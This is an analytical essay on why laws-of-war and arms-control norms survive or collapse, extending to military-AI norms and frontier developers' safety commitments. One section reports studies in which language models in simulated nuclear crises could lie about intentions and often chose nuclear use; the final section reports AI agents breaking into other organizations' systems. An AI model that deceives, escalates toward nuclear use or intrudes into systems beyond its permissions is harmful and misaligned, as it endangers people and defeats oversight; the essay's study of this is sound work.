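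The two sides in a war usually behaved alike. In more than nine cases out of ten, their records on a subject differed by no more than one level on a four-level compliance scale. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. In only seven cases in the data, one side deliberately kept a rule while the other broke it often and seriously, and all seven concerned wounded soldiers.

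These figures cannot prove retaliation, because two armies that both meant to break a rule from the start would leave much the same record. Morrow partly concedes this when he says that the speed of the second violation does not show its motive.

Compliance was best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The enemy may mistake an isolated crime for official policy and respond, and both sides then commit violations that neither government wanted.

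Morrow's coding makes the record on chemical weapons look somewhat better than it should. He assumed that any state could have made them, and he counted a state as fully compliant if specialist histories did not report that it had used them. His figures therefore include wars in which perhaps nobody considered using gas. Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, doubts how well the results apply today. He notes that wars between states have become less common, and that ratification is a poor guide to what a state will do now that almost every state has ratified the main treaties.

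Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, sets out the mathematics behind the study. In his model of a war as a series of battles, a government orders violations when

W − L > d / r

Here W is the value to the government of its position after winning the next battle, and L is the value of its position after losing. The violations raise its chance of winning that battle by r, and d is the harm it suffers from committing them. If a forbidden weapon adds little to the chance of victory, r is small, so d / r is large and the government holds back.

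The enemy's current choice does not affect this comparison, so restraint by one side gives the other no immediate reason to follow. Governments need a threat of later retaliation, which works only if both sides would be worse off when both break the rule. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, likewise argues that a state gains by ending a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if the enemy then stops obeying it too.

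### The cases side by side

The table scores the cases on the features that appear most often in these studies. "Reciprocity" means the prospect of a response in kind that would hurt the violator. "States needed" means the states whose refusal could defeat the norm.

| Norm | Bright line | Visibility | Marginal military value | Reciprocity | States needed | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
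| No gas on European battlefields, 1939–45 | Yes | High | Moderate | Strong | About five | Held in that war; the wider ban stands, though Iraq and Syria have broken it |
| No sinking of merchant ships without warning, 1939–45 | Yes, but hard to obey | High | High | Weak | A few naval powers | Collapsed within a year |
| No bombing of each other's cities, Britain and Germany, 1939–40 | No | High | High, as planners saw it | Strong | Two | Collapsed from August 1940 |
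| No nuclear use since 1945 | Yes | Very high | Disputed | Strong between nuclear powers, weak otherwise | Nine | Holds, despite Russian threats |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | Yes | Low for small underground tests | High | Strong | Three, or four with France | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Nuclear test pause since the 1990s | Yes | High above 500 tonnes, low near zero | Low for the United States, higher for China | Strong | Up to nine | Holds, under threat from Washington and Moscow |
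| No antipersonnel mines | Mostly | Medium | Low before 2022, higher since for Russia's neighbours | Weak | Many | Weakened: 162 members, five departures, one member in open violation |
| American observance of the torture ban | Absolute, with a vague threshold | Low | Low, though officials believed otherwise | Weak | One | Broken from 2002, restored in law by 2015 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | High until 2001, then low | Moderate | Strong | Two in law, three in practice | Ended in 2019 without a replacement |

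Gas seems to deserve a "moderate" score for military value, rather than the low one many people would give it. Armies had masks by 1939, and gas slows an attacker as well as a defender, but Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Its leaders seem to have believed that the Allies had them too. The norm against gas also held less completely than the usual story suggests. Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale, and Japan used it against China, which could not reply in kind. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine.

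The submarine rule was a bright line in the sense that any captain could tell whether he had obeyed it. Scharre and Lamberth also rightly classify it as a complicated rule, because it allowed attacks in some circumstances and forbade them in others. The rule was easy to understand, but a captain risked his boat by following it.

Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities, but no treaty on aerial bombing was in force, and the limit was much blurrier, since factories and railway yards lie inside cities. Reciprocity was strong, but an accident could easily set off retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how German bombers strayed over central London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, so the restraint that collapsed had held only between Britain and Germany, which could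 bomb each other.

The score for nuclear weapons is "disputed" because it depends on whose testimony one accepts about targets in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Mines get "medium" for visibility because anyone can find them but it can be hard to prove who laid them, as on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. The INF Treaty legally required the participation of only two states, but in practice it also needed China, whose missiles gave Washington a reason to leave that neither party could remove.

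### Gas and submarines

The cases of gas and submarines were alike in many ways. Britain and Germany had suffered from both weapons in the First World War, had accepted a 1925 ban on using gas and the 1936 agreement on submarines, and could see quickly when the enemy used either. Both rules were specific. Legro, who compared the rules on gas, submarines and bombing, rated the submarine rule at least as strong as the gas rule on specificity and his other measures, yet the submarine rule collapsed and the gas rule held.

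The submarine and gas cases differed in several ways at once. Sinking merchant ships could have starved Britain, while gas promised no comparable result. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning could lose a fight with a lightly armed merchant ship. Gas would have hurt both sides if the victim retaliated, but attacks on shipping hurt Britain more because it depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did. Morrow lists the submarine campaign among the early violations that favoured the violator even if the victim responded in kind, a group that includes at least eleven of the seventeen cases he examined.

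Legro argues that armed forces followed their established habits and preferences. The German navy saw submarines as the way to win a war against British trade, and most armies disliked gas because it did not fit their plans. The Pacific war supports this argument. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping immediately after Pearl Harbor, although its own supply ships were vulnerable. The Japanese navy, which wanted its submarines for attacking warships, never mounted a comparable campaign. Calculations about retaliation do not explain either decision well.

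The pair is strong evidence against the idea that a specific, visible, legally binding rule is enough for a norm to last. We cannot tell from it whether military value, practicality, the balance of retaliation or habit made the difference, because all four favored the same outcome.

### The two pauses in nuclear testing

Mostly the same governments made both pauses in nuclear testing. The pauses rested on similar promises and set the same limit, and neither was backed by a treaty in force. The second pause differs in that a monitoring network that did not exist in 1958 makes tests easier to detect, and tests have less military value because the United States can now maintain its warheads without exploding them.

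The way the first pause in nuclear testing ended suggests that military value mattered more than verification. The Soviet Union publicly announced that it would resume testing and then set off more than fifty devices, so better detectors would not have stopped it. Poor verification did prevent the three powers from turning their promises into a treaty, and in 1963 they banned the tests they could detect from a distance. Being able to detect tests therefore seems to have mattered more for reaching an agreement than for keeping the pause going without one.

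The end of the Cold War is a rival explanation for why the second pause has lasted so long. If it were the whole explanation, the pause should have ended soon after relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed in 2014 or 2022, but in 2026 it still holds, though under growing strain. The non-nuclear states also have a bigger stake in this pause than in the first, because of the bargain they made over the NPT in 1995.

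### Mines before and after 2022

The mine ban offers the clearest comparison, because we can follow the same states under the same treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all left after a large Russian invasion began to look possible in 2022 and antipersonnel mines began to look useful against it. The treaty's definition of a mine, its reporting provisions and its lack of formal inspections had not changed. These states had long lived beside Russia, and Russia had always been outside the ban.

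The military value of a weapon changes with the threat, so states that give up little by following a norm in one decade may give up a lot in the next. The comparison cannot separate the effect of mines' usefulness from the effect of a general fear of Russia. Estonia left the Mine Ban Treaty without any plan to buy mines, so its exit looks more like a signal of resolve than a judgment that mines would be useful.

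Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty, which makes it harder to explain everything by the threat from Russia. Norway's land border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long, a fraction of Finland's, so it gives up less by staying. It had also helped to create the treaty. The two countries differ both in how much they give up under the ban and in how much they identify with it, and we cannot tell how much each difference mattered.

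### The test ban and the INF Treaty

The test ban and the INF Treaty both set a physical limit, the first at zero yield and the second at a range in kilometres. In each case the United States accused Russia of small or well-hidden violations that outsiders could not confirm, and American officials also pointed to China. The testing pause has outlasted the INF Treaty, although the treaty looks far stronger on paper. The treaty was in force and for thirteen years had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, while the test ban has never entered into force.

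Scharre and Lamberth think that legal status has little or no effect on whether a limit succeeds. Morrow's finding that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity conflicts with this less than it seems to. He studied wartime behaviour, where each side can learn from a treaty in advance which acts will bring retaliation, and Scharre and Lamberth also accept that treaties help states to coordinate.

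Membership is the more important difference. The INF Treaty had only two active parties, and China benefited from their restraint without accepting the same limits. The pause in nuclear testing includes China, and almost every other state has signed the test ban treaty. A government that tests would face objections from states whose cooperation it needs, as India and Pakistan did in 1998.

The forbidden acts also differ in usefulness. Russia now reportedly fires ground-launched missiles at Ukrainian cities, whereas a nuclear test mostly gives scientists information that the Americans can get in other ways. The two cases therefore support the explanations that a norm lasts because the forbidden act has low military value or because the norm has broad membership. They do not support the idea that a formal treaty with inspections is enough.

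The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, and the American pause in nuclear testing had lasted 34 by December 2026. The pause may yet fail for reasons similar to those that ended the treaty.

### How much weight each feature can bear

Military value matches the outcomes better than any other column in the table. The same would be true if norms had no effect, so the most informative cases are those where a state gave up something useful. In a few cases a state did. Truman would not attack the Yalu dam with a nuclear weapon, and Finland went without anti-personnel mines from 2012 until it changed its mind in 2025. Such cases are rarer than accounts of successful norms suggest.

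The torture case also shows that the perceived value of r matters more than its real value. Morrow's formula treats r as known, but frightened governments have to guess it, and they may guess too high.

**Bright lines** probably help governments coordinate and notice a breach. Scharre and Lamberth observe that total bans on a weapon have generally done better than rules allowing it in some circumstances, and they speculate that states might have controlled submarines by banning them outright. However, Britain proposed a ban at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and the other naval powers refused. States tend to accept total bans on weapons they do not much want, so low military value explains some of the success attributed to simplicity.

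Morrow's evidence on clarity is mixed. He reports in one passage that the legal clarity of a violation has little real effect on how strongly the other side responds, and in another that states respond more strongly to clear violations. A more detailed result partly reconciles these findings, since clarity strengthened the response when the two sides had not both ratified the treaty and made no difference when they had. But only ten violations between ratifying states were in real legal dispute, too few to settle the question.

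Panke and Petersohn's argument fits the two cases of norms that gave way. American lawyers could narrow the torture ban because "severe" was vague, and the ban later recovered. Nobody could reinterpret the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit, so Russia cheated and the United States left. A precise rule makes violations harder to excuse, but governments can't reinterpret it when their situation changes.

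**Visibility** does little on its own. Both sides in the Second World War could see ships sinking and cities burning, yet the attacks continued. Everyone can see Russia's use of mines, but the states that object have not been able to stop it. Exposure did help to restore the torture ban, because the US Senate, the courts and allied governments were prepared to act on what they learned. Lesch argues in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* that violations can even develop a norm when courts and expert committees rule on them, as European human rights bodies did when they worked out a definition of torture in the 1960s and 1970s. Exposure of Russia's INF Treaty violations gave the United States a reason to leave the treaty.

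A new count from Uppsala University suggests that states have rarely arranged to check on each other. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Some let an independent body check compliance, some have states report on themselves, and some only let states raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the treaties, had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

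Wan and colleagues conclude that treaties without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse. But their count of treaties, which came out of a two-day research event, records how states designed the treaties, not whether they obeyed them. The 1925 ban on using gas had no verification, yet it outlasted both the INF Treaty and New START. The count does show that verified agreements are unusual and that most of them date from a short period around the end of the Cold War. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements need both mutual trust and a shared sense of danger.

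**Reciprocity** can preserve a norm or destroy it. Fear of retaliation restrained gas warfare, but retaliation also turned a navigation error over London into the bombing of both London and Berlin. The treatment of German-held prisoners is often cited as evidence of reciprocity's power. Chilton reports that about 4 per cent of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, against 57 per cent of captured Soviet soldiers. The Soviet Union had not ratified the main treaty on prisoners, which fits Morrow's theory. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned for millions of them to starve, so ratification would probably not have saved most of the Soviet prisoners.

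Some restraint needs no threat of retaliation in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, and Congress limited interrogators without requiring anything of al-Qaeda in return. A broader definition of reciprocity would cover part of this restraint. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* includes the wish to be seen as lawful and civilized, so soldiers treat prisoners well partly to gain that recognition. That is plausible, but reciprocity defined this broadly is hard to distinguish from a norm. Morrow's data are less encouraging about restraint without a treaty. Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of all, partly because of aerial bombing, on which no treaty had ever entered into force.

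**The number of states** affects agreement and survival differently. Lamberth and Scharre are right that a limit is easier to reach with fewer parties. But a norm with two parties ends when one leaves, whereas the mine ban has survived five departures. Wide membership helps only if it includes the states most tempted to break the rule, as it does for the testing pause but not for the mine ban.

### Whether failed norms die

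Several of the collapses in the table look less final over a longer period. Percy and Sandholtz examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states declare war before fighting. They argue that norms become obsolete, or states modify or replace them, and that a norm dies only when the activity it regulated vanishes. Panke and Petersohn had earlier classified the submarine norm as dead.

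Events support Percy and Sandholtz in some of these cases. The nuclear test pause of 1958 failed, but it led to the partial ban of 1963 and later to the present pause, which again covers the underground tests that the partial ban allowed. States replaced the vague pre-war limits on bombing with a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids treating a whole city as a single target. The submarine rules survived in law, though no one was willing to enforce them against all sides. At Nuremberg the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but did not count this in his sentence, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

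The INF Treaty is harder to fit into the theory. Seven years after it ended, both sides have the missiles it banned, and Russia has withdrawn even its promise not to deploy them first. A government deciding whether to rely on a particular limit needs to know whether that limit will hold in the next crisis. It gets little help from the argument that the wider norm of nuclear restraint survives, or from the eventual recovery of a related norm.

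### Limits of the comparison

The table has nine rows and five features. Even with only three values per feature, there would be 243 possible combinations, so nearly every explanation fits some of the cases and no statistical method could choose between them. Lesch and Zimmermann list more possible explanations, including coercion by powerful states, stigma and precedent. Morrow's dataset is much larger, but it stops in 1991 and covers only conduct during wars between states.

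Scholars also chose these cases because they were famous as successes or failures. In Morrow's data, conduct at sea has the third-best record of eight subjects, although the submarine campaigns of the World Wars alone would suggest that limits on naval warfare almost always fail. Quiet successes rarely attract much study. Scharre and Lamberth mention the bans on blinding lasers and on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, which have held so far, though few states have had much reason to break them.

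Knowing the outcome probably affects the scores as well. Scorers can easily call a weapon useless because nobody used it, or a rule impractical because it collapsed. The best fix would be to have people score each norm from documents written before its main test, without knowing what happened next. This is hard for the Second World War, because everyone knows how it ended. It would be easier for new norms, because scholars could record their features now and compare them with the outcomes later.

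The cases also influenced each other. The stigma on gas helped create the stigma on nuclear weapons. A change in American policy can also weaken several norms in the same year, as it did with the norms against mines and nuclear testing in late 2025. Those two cases are therefore not separate confirmations of a theory.

Finally, the results depend on when one looks, and not only for the INF Treaty. In 2021 the mine ban would have looked close to ending mine-laying by governments. A year before Congress wrote the limits on interrogation into law, Kutz thought the American norm against torture was probably dead, though he allowed in Ethics & International Affairs that norms can lie dormant and then revive.

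## Norms on military AI

Diplomats and campaigners have proposed two limits on military AI that resemble the older norms. They want only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They also want humans to keep control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. No treaty contains either limit. Most nuclear-armed states have accepted the nuclear limit in some form, but in November 2026 a conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding rule for autonomous weapons.

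### Human control over nuclear use

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government explained what counts as control, or how much of the work leading up to a decision the sentence covers. Other commitments differ on exactly this point:

| Date | Who made the commitment | Wording |
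|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" |
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper for the NPT review conference | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
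| December 2024 | US Congress, in the annual defence law | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, as the US treasury secretary described it | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" |

If an AI system warns a president of an incoming attack and ranks the possible responses, and the president picks the top one, then under the 2024 statement humans have kept control of the decision. The 2022 US wording is stricter because it also covers the information a president acts on, but a new administration can drop it.

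*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though this may only mean that officers have their orders in advance. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order after the leadership was dead, though officers in a bunker still had to act.

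In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in systems used to command nuclear weapons, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. Opponents in committee included France, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to UN records, and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

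These votes look inconsistent with the promises, but the nuclear states may have had other objections. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, language these governments often vote against. They still missed a chance to state their separate promises in a common form.

AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on television the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he narrowed the promise to "major military actions". The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*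 (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to ensure AI always stays under human control, which sounds more like a proposal than an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering. A treasury secretary's summary is weak evidence of a commitment, and this one is less precise than the 2024 sentence.

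### Why the nuclear line is clear but hard to check

The rule that a human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons is about as simple as the zero-yield standard for nuclear tests, but violations would be even harder for other states to detect. Even a small nuclear test shakes the ground, while a change in launch software leaves nothing for outsiders to observe. No nuclear power will open its command system to inspectors, because they might learn how to block a launch order.

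Automation would help a military mainly by speeding up its response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less, so a leader might have only minutes to respond. But a state whose own submarines would survive the attack can wait. Haste is also dangerous when the warning is wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

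Survey experiments cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) suggest that nuclear threats may also be more credible when backed by automated systems, because humans have less control over those systems. To gain this advantage, a government would have to announce the system, which would reveal that it had broken the norm. A government that automated its forces for speed could keep the automation secret.

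Leaders have a selfish reason to observe the norm that humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, unlike most of the older norms. A president who let a machine decide would give away the greatest power of the office, so the norm will probably hold in its literal form. The more likely failure is that leaders keep the final decision but come to rely on AI advice they have no time to question.

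### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Three studies from 2026 tested what language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, recommend in a nuclear crisis. Officials could use these models to summarize intelligence or draft options, though nobody proposes letting them launch weapons.

Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. The models played 21 games, some with a deadline.

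At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a lesser escalation by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing.

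Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that testers should not trust a model just because it looks restrained in one kind of scenario.

Jensen and colleagues got almost the opposite result with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions, collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose a nuclear threat 8 to 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the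 United States.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game between two countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. It was also much less likely to launch when English instructions told it to reason in Japanese, and it then often raised moral objections unprompted. Five of the other models mostly launched in every language.

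GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis against another model | Tactical weapons in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question at a time | Under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | The last move of a game against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

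The results are not directly comparable, since a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a question offers only one. But a model that had learned the nuclear taboo would not go from almost never choosing to use them to almost always doing so when researchers change the set-up. The models' answers seem to depend mostly on what the scenario rewards. Americans' support for a nuclear strike in survey experiments also changed with the wording, but less than the models' answers did.

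The games are weak evidence about how human leaders would behave. Nobody dies when a model plays a game, and Payne suggests that the taboo may rest partly on a horror that models do not feel. The American officials in the Cold War games were also only playing, but they played in front of colleagues. The studies also don't show what a military system would recommend, since armed forces would give a model their own instructions and documents. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions for comparison. The results still give officials a good reason to distrust any single answer from a model.

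### Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to choose and attack targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers to its target is not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons do not need AI.

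Members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The convention has 128 members, and all of them must agree to any new rule.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Before the review conference opened on 16 November, an expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible text but left open whether it would be legally binding. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiations.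 Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker text. Governments will spend two years drawing up an instrument by consensus, then recommend whether it should be binding. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling from the first day (Antena 3, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

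News reports differ on which states besides Russia obstructed a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States and Israel. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that the American delegates looked for a compromise, and that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred an agreement without legal force. It lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states open to a new protocol. China gives up little by supporting one, because its earlier papers defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly, for example as impossible to switch off, that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

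Votes at the UN suggest broader agreement than the Geneva talks do. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. But the states with the most at stake often did not support these resolutions. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, Russia voted against, and China, India, Israel, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which left the Mine Ban Treaty about a year later, also abstained.

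### Summits and American policy

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has sought voluntary commitments, but support from the great powers has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

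American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but they can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A commander who activates a weapon after studying the area it will search may have exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody approved the particular target. The directive governs how people design, test and use such weapons, so it is closer to a safety procedure than to a limit.

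### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the dispute over human control extended to a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The contract was worth up to $200 million and allowed military use of Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. It said it had no plans for either of the excluded uses, but that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

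Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, writing that AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted partly autonomous weapons and said fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. His limit was closer to a moratorium than a taboo, since better technology would remove the reason for it.

The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain, a measure meant mainly for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

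OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract also kept its models from directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The qualification removes much of the limit, because the Pentagon's directive requires appropriate judgment, not human control of each strike. If one company refuses to take part, a buyer with several suppliers can usually find another, so one company's refusal is a poor substitute for a rule that binds the armed forces.

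### Drones in Ukraine and the problem of proof

Pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine by radio, and both sides jam the signal. Software can now take over for the last few hundred metres, so if the link fails, the drone keeps following the target its pilot chose. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A drone that searches for targets itself needs additional software but much the same hardware, and Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia already has such a drone, the V2U.

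The military gain appears large from these figures, but the proposed norm would still allow drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which both armies also fly. Nobody can jam the fibre link, and the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so fibre does not help an army that is short of pilots or wants to launch hundreds of drones at once. The value of full autonomy is high and probably rising, though lower than it appears from a comparison with jammed radio drones.

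A violation would be very hard to prove. The wreck of a drone might reveal what its software could do, but not whether somebody had approved the target, and public information often leaves this unclear even for well-known systems. The problem is worse when AI suggests targets and people approve them, because if officers approve targets at great speed, outsiders cannot tell whether they judged each one. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, and that the United States and Israel have used AI-based targeting systems there and in Gaza.

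Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither specifies how much attention a person must give to a target. A government could keep either phrase while lowering the standard, as with "severe" pain in the torture convention.

### A narrower ban and the blinding laser

Several bodies have therefore asked for a ban based on the target instead of the degree of control. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of private groups, want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants this ban and would include weapons that target people "by design or in practice". They would also ban weapons whose effects people cannot predict or control, and restrict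 other autonomous weapons. Autonomous systems that shoot down missiles could stay in use, since they don't target people.

The best precedent comes from the same convention. In October 1995 its members banned lasers designed "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The protocol is only a few paragraphs long and allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they blind somebody by accident. No army had yet fielded blinding lasers widely, although China was offering one for export and the United States was developing its own. Both countries and Russia have since joined, and the ban has held.

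A rule against autonomous weapons that target people partly answers the objection that limits on such weapons are too vague. Engineers have to decide what a weapon's sensors look for, so a ban on targeting human bodies is much clearer than a requirement for "meaningful control". The Mine Ban Treaty already sets a similar limit, because an antipersonnel mine is in effect a crude autonomous weapon that targets people.

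However, blinding lasers were easier to ban than drones that hunt infantry would be. Armies had little use for the lasers because they could shoot enemy soldiers instead, but the drones would be far more useful against Russia's attacks on foot in Ukraine. Investigators can also recognize a laser wound to the eye, but they cannot tell from the body of a soldier killed by a drone whether a person or software chose the target. A programmer could adapt software that recognizes trucks to recognize people, perhaps without any visible change to the weapon. The convention has also added no new ban on a type of weapon since the 1990s.

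The powerful states might still come to want a ban for their own protection. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. If anyone could buy cheap drones that hunt soldiers, large armies would lose some of their advantage, and guarding politicians would become much more dangerous. If the United States, Russia and China fear this more than they value the weapons, they would have a reason to accept a narrow ban. They are now spending heavily on military AI, and the expert group's new mandate runs until 2028.

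## Norms on developing the most capable AI models

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, wrote the main limit on AI development themselves. They promised to stop or slow down when a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic did more than any other company to popularize this promise, but removed it from its own policy in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training anyway, after their agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into other organizations' systems.

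### How the expectation formed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three policies work in much the same way. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, including better protection against theft of its *weights*, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Under Anthropic's version, the company also had to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

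Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, signed a common set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the authority to check them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

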